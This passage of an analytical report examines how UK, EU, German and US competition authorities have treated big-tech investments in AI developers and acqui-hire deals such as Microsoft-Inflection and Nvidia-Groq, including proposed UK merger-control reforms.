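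If so, scrutiny may have achieved part of what a formal remedy would have. But the CMA can enforce a remedy, whereas Microsoft and OpenAI made no commitment to the CMA to keep the new terms. The CMA could open a new case if the companies restored exclusivity, though it would again have to show that Microsoft had risen to de facto control.

The Law Society of Ireland's *Britain ends probe into Microsoft's AI deal* reports that Foxglove, a digital-rights group, said the outcome showed the CMA had been "defanged", and pointed to the government's call for regulators to support economic growth. Macfarlanes thought the facts supported the decision, but that the CMA might be relieved to avoid a contentious review while the government was focused on growth and investment. Neither offers direct evidence that politics changed the result. The European Commission, which does not answer to the UK government,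 had already found no lasting control.

Joel Bamford, the CMA's executive director for mergers, replied that without a change of control the partnership "does not qualify for review" under UK merger law. According to ITPro's *The CMA just dropped its probe into the Microsoft–OpenAI deal*, he added that this was a question of jurisdiction and not a clean bill of health. Parliament set the tests in the Enterprise Act, and the CMA can't ignore them just because a partnership looks worrying. This answers the complaint that the CMA should have examined competitive harm in 2025, but it doesn't explain why the inquiry took so long.

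Others thought the CMA had gone too far. MLex's *UK decision not to probe Microsoft-Mistral leaves more questions than answers* called the grounds for suspecting Microsoft of influence over Mistral "threadbare at best". It argued that the dependency test was so vague that it could cast suspicion on almost any large technology company's investment in an AI developer, which might discourage investors. The objection has some merit because the CMA gave no figure for how much computing power a developer can buy from its investor before it becomes dependent. However, the size of later investments suggests that the test has not deterred the largest companies.

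### The partnerships in 2026

OpenAI has since become much less tied to Microsoft. In October 2025 its for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, which must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Microsoft kept its exclusivity over OpenAI's API at that point, and OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Under new terms agreed in April 2026, Microsoft's licence is non-exclusive and runs until 2032, and OpenAI can sell its products on any cloud, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology*. OpenAI (2026) still describes Microsoft as its primary cloud partner, and Microsoft remains a major shareholder, according to Neowin's *OpenAI goes multi-cloud as Microsoft agreement shifts to non-exclusive*.

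Amazon has become the second very large investor in OpenAI whose cloud OpenAI has promised to use. In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion, and OpenAI in turn added $100 billion over eight years to its existing $38 billion contract with Amazon's cloud business, AWS, according to index.vn's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise partnership to end exclusivity*.

Anthropic's investors still can't outvote its founders. The company filed to list its shares in October 2026, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that its strategic business partners mostly hold non-voting shares. A company set up by the co-founders will have 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and an independent trust will choose a majority of the board. The exhibits to the filing cap Amazon's stake at 12%, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn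 chip notes*.

The commercial ties have grown much larger since the CMA looked at them. Amazon has invested $18 billion, up from the $4 billion in the CMA's decision, and Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion on AWS by April 2036, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). The share of Anthropic's revenue that comes through cloud marketplaces, where cloud providers sell AI models to their own customers, rose from 11% in 2023 to 48% in the first half of 2026. In 2024 the CMA described this route to market only as potentially important.

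Suppliers also finance the developer directly. Rijo reported that Google can make $30 billion of its funding conditional on Anthropic's revenue, and that the chip company Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of notes from Anthropic instead of cash for leased chips. A revenue condition gives Google less power than a free choice to withhold money would, because Anthropic can meet a revenue target without adopting a strategy that Google prefers. But the public versions of the contracts omit the targets, so it is hard to tell how demanding they are.

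These changes support the CMA's view that Microsoft could not determine OpenAI's policy, since a company under Microsoft's control could hardly have taken its products to Amazon. They also support the critics' view that developers depend on a few very large companies. Both views can be true because UK merger control depends on whether a particular investor has influence. A developer that divides its needs among Amazon, Google and Microsoft may give none of them enough influence to meet that test, even if it could not operate without them as a group.

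There is less evidence that scrutiny caused the changes. The January 2025 change came while the UK inquiry was still open, but the more important change, in April 2026, came more than a year after it closed. OpenAI also had strong commercial reasons to want more computing power and access to customers on other clouds. Anthropic had two cloud suppliers before the CMA opened its cases.

Amazon's partnership with Anthropic could now raise the same timing problem that the CMA had with OpenAI. Anthropic's revenue reached $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to a headline linked by Rijo, and 1% of that would exceed the UK's current £100 million turnover threshold. So the size test that ended the 2024 case may no longer prevent a review. But if Amazon already had material influence in 2024, a larger investment would generally count as a new merger only if it gave Amazon de facto control.

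### Plans to change the UK tests

Critics say the UK tests let the CMA review deals that companies could reasonably have expected to fall outside its powers, an argument set out in Latham & Watkins' *UK government consults on significant legislative changes to merger control regime* (2026). In January 2026, the government proposed closed lists to make the CMA's jurisdiction more predictable.

Under the UK government's proposals, the CMA would have to measure share of supply by value, cost, price, quantity, capacity or number of workers. It would lose its power to use "some other criterion, of whatever nature", according to Mondaq's *UK government consults on proposals to improve the mergers and markets regimes*. This would not have changed the result for Amazon and Anthropic, because the CMA failed to find a suitable share of supply even with the wider power.

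The law firm Davis Polk thinks the CMA would keep wide discretion because the listed factors for material influence and de facto control would be so broad. One possible factor, access to confidential strategic information, might make it easier to show that an investor has influence over an AI developer. Mondaq called this factor novel and warned that many passive investors want such information without seeking to influence the company. Amazon's and Google's rights to consult Anthropic's management could become more important under such a test, depending on what information they receive.

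The consultation closed on 31 March 2026, according to Paul, Weiss' *UK government consults on sweeping reforms to the mergers and markets regimes*, which also asked why such a large change was necessary when CMA interventions had already fallen sharply. The government was still considering the new lists in the second quarter, according to Akin's *Q2 2026* (2026), and plans to legislate when Parliament has time. Closed lists alone would not help the CMA with a case like OpenAI's, in which an investor gains influence over a developer years before the developer has much business in the UK.

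## Whether hiring a team amounts to buying a business

In the cloud partnerships, authorities asked whether an investor could steer a developer that remained a separate company. In an acqui-hire, the buyer has little need to influence the start-up once it employs the people who ran it. Authorities instead have to decide whether the buyer took over a business or only recruited some staff and licensed some technology. Microsoft's deal with Inflection is the most useful example because authorities in the UK, the EU and Germany all examined it and published their conclusions.

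### The Inflection deal

Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman founded Inflection in 2022. The company trained its own language models and offered Pi, a free chatbot designed to be a friendly companion. On 19 March 2024 Microsoft announced that it had hired Suleyman to run a new consumer AI division, with Simonyan as chief scientist. Almost all of Inflection's other staff moved too.

The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) describes four agreements that accompanied the job offers:

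- Microsoft paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property.
- Microsoft paid Inflection and its shareholders to give up any legal claims over the hiring.
- Microsoft increased an existing line of credit to Inflection and removed restrictions on its use.
- Some of the staff who had moved would give Inflection technical support for a transitional period.

The CMA removed the prices from the published decision. Singh, in *US FTC to scrutinize Big Tech's talent acquisition deals, Bloomberg News reports*, put the deal at $650 million.

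Microsoft told the CMA that it had no reason to buy all of Inflection, because it already had a chatbot, Copilot, and did not want Pi's users or brand. The CMA thought Microsoft's internal documents supported this "to an extent" but also showed other motives, which the CMA withheld. Microsoft's explanation is plausible, and it also suggests that the team and the technology were the parts of Inflection worth paying for.

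### Why the CMA treated the team as a business

UK merger law applies to "enterprises", which the Enterprise Act defines as the activities, or part of the activities, of a business. A buyer can therefore acquire an enterprise without acquiring the company that ran it. But the UK Supreme Court held in a 2015 case about the ferry operator SeaFrance that "bare assets" are not enough. A company that only buys equipment and hires workers it could have found separately on the open market has not acquired an enterprise. The CMA looks for some extra benefit from the assets having already been used together, and for some continuity between the old business and what the buyer does with them.

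Microsoft argued that it had only hired people. Each employee chose whether to resign and accept an offer, no minimum number had to accept, and some stayed or went elsewhere. Inflection kept Pi and remained free to license its technology to anyone. Microsoft said it needed its own licence only so that the new recruits could use what they knew without the risk of a lawsuit.

The CMA looked at the substance of the deal. The agreement to waive legal claims had to be in place before Microsoft made its offers, so the resignations were connected. Microsoft gained a team with established projects and ways of working that could start on its products immediately. AI models also go out of date quickly without people to develop them, which makes the team the core of the business. The CMA concluded that the staff and their know-how would have amounted to an enterprise even without the licence.

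This reasoning seems right for Inflection, which needed help from its former employees to keep operating. It is less helpful for a deal in which the buyer hires the founders but not most of the engineers. The CMA set no minimum number of employees and said each case depends on its facts.

The deal also had to pass a size test. Inflection's UK turnover was too low, so the CMA used the share-of-supply test, which requires a combined share of at least 25%, and counted UK visits to chatbot websites in February 2024. Microsoft and Inflection together had between 60% and 70% of visits, nearly all of them to OpenAI's ChatGPT. The CMA included ChatGPT because Microsoft had been able to materially influence OpenAI since 2019, although that influence was too old for the CMA to review in its own right. Microsoft's Copilot and Inflection's Pi each had 5% or less, so on this measure the deal would have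 failed the test without ChatGPT.

Microsoft objected that the figures left out mobile apps and that it had acquired no market share, since Pi stayed with Inflection. The CMA accepted that the figures had limits but thought them a reasonable proxy. It measured Pi's share just before the deal to reflect what the team had been doing. Microsoft had little reason to challenge this in court, because the CMA later cleared the deal.

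### Why the CMA cleared the deal

The CMA invited comments in April 2024, opened its formal inquiry on 16 July and cleared the deal on 4 September, according to its case page, *Microsoft / Inflection inquiry* (2024). The CMA considered whether Microsoft had removed a significant competitor in consumer chatbots or in the underlying models.

Inflection's chatbot, Pi, ranked tenth of the 14 chatbots in the web data and was much smaller than the ninth. Its share of visits stayed roughly the same between January and April 2024, while many rivals grew. Inflection's latest model performed about as well as many competitors' models on standard tests, and the company believed Pi's emotional intelligence set it apart. Most competitors knew little about Pi, and many said other chatbots had similar qualities. Microsoft regularly tracked other rivals in its internal documents but seldom mentioned Inflection.

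Inflection had only begun to offer its models to businesses. One potential customer could not identify anything distinctive about Inflection, and another said that larger developers could provide similar features. The CMA also considered whether Inflection might have become a stronger competitor later, but decided that the evidence suggested it would not.

Two competitors named Inflection's engineers and managers as one of its main strengths. This is consistent with the CMA clearing the deal, because a team can be very valuable to Microsoft without having posed much of a threat to it. But the CMA compared the deal only with the situation beforehand, since nobody had proposed another comparison. So it did not examine whether a smaller rival might have become stronger by hiring the same people.

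### How the European Commission lost the case

The European Commission (2024) also thought that Microsoft had taken over a business. It found that the deal included everything necessary to transfer Inflection's position in AI models and chatbots to Microsoft. Inflection had announced that it would switch its focus to building AI for business customers. The Commission therefore regarded the agreements together as a concentration, the EU term for a merger. It had found that the investment in OpenAI did not give Microsoft lasting control, but OpenAI still had its own managers and staff, while most of Inflection's now worked for Microsoft.

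The deal was below the EU's turnover thresholds, and the companies had not notified it in any member state. The Commission tried to use Article 22 of the EU Merger Regulation, which lets member states ask it to examine a smaller merger that affects trade between them and threatens competition in their territory. It invited requests in July 2024, and seven member states made them.

The Commission had been using Article 22 in this way since 2021, to catch purchases of promising companies with little revenue. The first was the genetic analysis company Illumina's purchase of Grail, a developer of cancer blood tests with no revenue anywhere. France and other countries referred that deal to the Commission even though their own laws gave them no power to review it. The Commission blocked the deal and fined Illumina €432 million for completing it too early.

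On 3 September 2024 the EU's highest court annulled the Commission's decisions to accept the Illumina referrals. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Illumina-Grail merger* (2024) explains that a national authority cannot refer a deal that it has no power to examine itself. Companies must be able to tell easily whether a deal needs review and by whom, and thresholds help them do so. According to Macfarlanes' *Illumina/Grail*, the court found that the EU had created Article 22 mainly for countries without merger laws, and not to fill gaps left by turnover thresholds.

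The Commission had until 19 September to decide whether to take the Inflection case, but it made no decision because all seven countries withdrew their requests after the judgment. The Dutch competition authority, ACM, had made one of the requests. Its *European Court of Justice takes away opportunity to assess acquisition by Microsoft* says that Pi's user base had grown substantially in a short time, and that Microsoft might have eliminated an innovative new entrant. The CMA's figures make that less likely, at least in the UK, and an EU investigation might well have ended in clearance too. But the ACM was asking for an investigation and had not concluded that the deal was harmful.

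### Germany and the call-in powers

Germany then considered the deal under its own law. The Bundeskartellamt's *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (29 November 2024) calls the deal a "de facto takeover". Microsoft had paid more than €400 million, enough to meet Germany's price threshold, but the authority decided that Pi had too few German users for Inflection to have substantial operations there. Microsoft's investment in OpenAI had also avoided review because OpenAI lacked substantial operations in Germany before 2023.

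All three authorities accepted that hiring a team could amount to a merger, but only the CMA could examine the effects on competition. The EU and German authorities could not, because Inflection's business was too small. In the Inflection case, the Commission judged the agreements as a whole. The Next Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* overlooks this when it suggests that such deals may escape EU rules because neither a licence nor a round of hiring is a concentration by itself.

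Under the Court of Justice's ruling, a country can still refer a small deal to the Commission if its own law lets it review that deal, as a call-in power does. In autumn 2024 Macfarlanes counted eight EU countries with such powers: Denmark, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovenia and Sweden. Czechia, Finland, France and the Netherlands were seeking them or had indicated that they might. The ACM said a call-in power would let it review a deal like Inflection's itself or refer it to the Commission.

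Countries' call-in powers differ, including in how strong a local connection they require, so an AI start-up with few users in a country may still escape review there. Macfarlanes warned that differing national powers could bring back the uncertainty that the court wanted to avoid. The firm also thought that lowering the EU's turnover thresholds would force too many harmless deals into review, and that a legal test aimed at purchases of promising small rivals would be a better long-term solution.

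### The later deals

Senators Elizabeth Warren, Richard Blumenthal and Ron Wyden described six deals in a letter to the FTC and the Justice Department on 4 February 2026 (Senator Warren's office, 2026). The letter gives no payment figures for the Adept or Character.AI deals and mentions no specific US inquiry into the Scale AI or Windsurf deals.

| Deal | Reported payment | People hired | Licence or stake | Reported US inquiry |
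|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection, March 2024 | About $650 million | Two of three founders and almost all staff | Non-exclusive licence | FTC investigation |
| Amazon and Adept, June 2024 | Not stated | Co-founders | Licence | Informal FTC inquiry |
| Google and Character.AI, August 2024 | Not stated | Co-founders | Licence | Justice Department investigation |
| Meta and Scale AI, June 2025 | More than $14 billion | Chief executive and other leading staff | 49% stake | None mentioned |
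| Google and Windsurf, July 2025 | $2.4 billion | Chief executive, another co-founder and research team | Non-exclusive licence | None mentioned |
| Nvidia and Groq, December 2025 | $17 billion or $20 billion | Founder, president and other staff | Non-exclusive licence | Justice Department investigation |

The senators put the Groq deal at $20 billion, while Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia's licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) gives $17 billion. The Next Web suggested that the larger figure might include the cost of hiring the staff, but could not confirm it.

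Meta's deal differs from the others because Meta bought shares. It acquired almost half of Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI models, and hired the company's chief executive. To challenge the deal, the US agencies would not first need to show that a licence and a set of job offers amounted to buying assets.

Nvidia has used the licence-and-hire structure at least three times. In September 2025 it licensed technology from Enfabrica, which makes equipment for connecting AI chips. It also paid the AI developer Poolside $6 billion for a licence and hired 109 of its staff, according to The Next Web. This pattern may help investigators argue that the structure was deliberate, though a company could reuse it because it is a quick way to get people and technology.

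### The US response

In January 2026 Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, said the agency was beginning to examine acqui-hires to make sure they were not "an attempt to get around" merger review. He blamed the Biden administration's aggressive antitrust enforcement for encouraging them, as Singh reported. The first three deals in the table fit that explanation, but the other three came in 2025, after the administration changed. Strict enforcement may have helped start the practice, but companies evidently still saw advantages in it under Ferguson.

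The senators agreed with Ferguson that the deals needed scrutiny but went further, asking the agencies to block or reverse any that broke the law. They also cited the HSR Act's rule against avoiding the duty to notify. If companies use a transaction or "other device" for the purpose of avoiding the Act, the agencies must ignore the device and apply the Act to the substance of the deal.

To use the rule against an acqui-hire, the government would have to prove that the companies chose the structure to avoid filing, and not just because they wanted the staff without the rest of the business. It would also have to show that the deal was in substance an acquisition that required a filing, which depends on the unsettled question of whether a team and a non-exclusive licence count as "assets". Even then, the government would have proved only that the companies should have notified the deal. Whether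 the deal harmed competition is a separate question under the Clayton Act.

The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured the Groq deal to avoid antitrust scrutiny. Reuters, citing the New York Times, reported on 9 September 2026 that the department opened the inquiry soon after the deal's announcement in December 2025 and has sent Nvidia a formal request for information. The department could fine Nvidia but is unlikely to try to undo the deal. HSR fines accumulate by the day, so even a long violation would cost Nvidia little compared with what it paid for Groq's technology and staff.

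An acqui-hire would also be difficult to reverse in practice. A court could cancel a licence, but it could not make engineers return to their old employer or remove what they had taught their new colleagues. Review before closing therefore matters more for an acqui-hire than for an ordinary purchase, where the buyer can at least sell the company again.

Nvidia is buying all of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, for $12.9 billion, so the Justice Department does not first have to argue that the deal is an acquisition. Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, wrote that officials were asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI.

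### What happens to the companies left behind

Defenders of acqui-hires can point out that employees are free to change jobs and that the start-up keeps its technology. Investors may also do better than if the founders had resigned, since the buyer pays to license the technology and sometimes for a waiver of legal claims. Microsoft gave the CMA examples of AI teams that had left established companies and built strong competitors. A rule that made it hard for teams to move could prevent some start-ups like these from forming.

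However, merger review need not restrict individual resignations. In Inflection's case, the CMA examined a coordinated package of job offers, payments and licences, and cleared it after assessing its effects. The stronger objection is to the cost and delay of reviewing deals that, like this one, turn out to be harmless.

Critics reply that the start-up may continue to exist but no longer compete. Inflection appointed a new chief executive on the day of the announcement and turned to business customers. Five months later, it said it would limit how much free users could talk to Pi, to save computing power for its new business. Microsoft cited Pi's survival as evidence that it had not taken over Inflection's activities. But Inflection had already changed its focus, which supports the Commission's view that it had left its old position to Microsoft.

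Windsurf, which made an AI coding assistant, found a buyer within weeks. Cognition AI, which also makes AI coding tools, acquired what remained of the company in July 2025, including its product and staff. Scale AI did worse. Within weeks of Meta's investment it cut 200 employees and stopped working with 500 contractors, and by December 2025 one investor was comparing it to a "gutted fish", according to the senators' February letter. Its largest customer, Google, and many others had left because they now saw it as part of Meta. Meta's stake was probably at least as damaging as the loss of the chief executive, since customers had reason to worry about sharing data with a company partly owned by a competitor.

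Groq is the most important test of the critics' argument because it competed with Nvidia, which was far more dominant in its market than Microsoft was in chatbots. In a second letter, published by Senator Warren's office (2026) on 19 March, Warren and Blumenthal told Nvidia that it controlled roughly 90% of the market for high-end data-centre graphics chips. Groq's chips were an alternative for running AI models, which the senators described as a more competitive business than training them. They argued that the licence would become less valuable to other companies because the engineers who could improve the technology now worked for Nvidia.

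The letter also cites a report that OpenAI's talks with Groq about using its chips ended after the Nvidia deal. OpenAI later agreed to buy from Nvidia a large amount of computing capacity for running its models. This is better evidence of lost competition than anything the CMA found about Inflection, though OpenAI might have chosen Nvidia anyway.

Reuters reported that Nvidia defends the deal as good for innovation, entrepreneurs and consumers. The innovation claim has some support, because Nvidia announced a new processor using Groq's technology less than three months after the deal. Groq might have taken much longer to reach as many customers on its own. But a faster product from the dominant supplier does not replace the pressure that an independent rival puts on its prices. Groq has been raising $650 million to rebuild, and its success or failure will show how well it can still compete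 with Nvidia.
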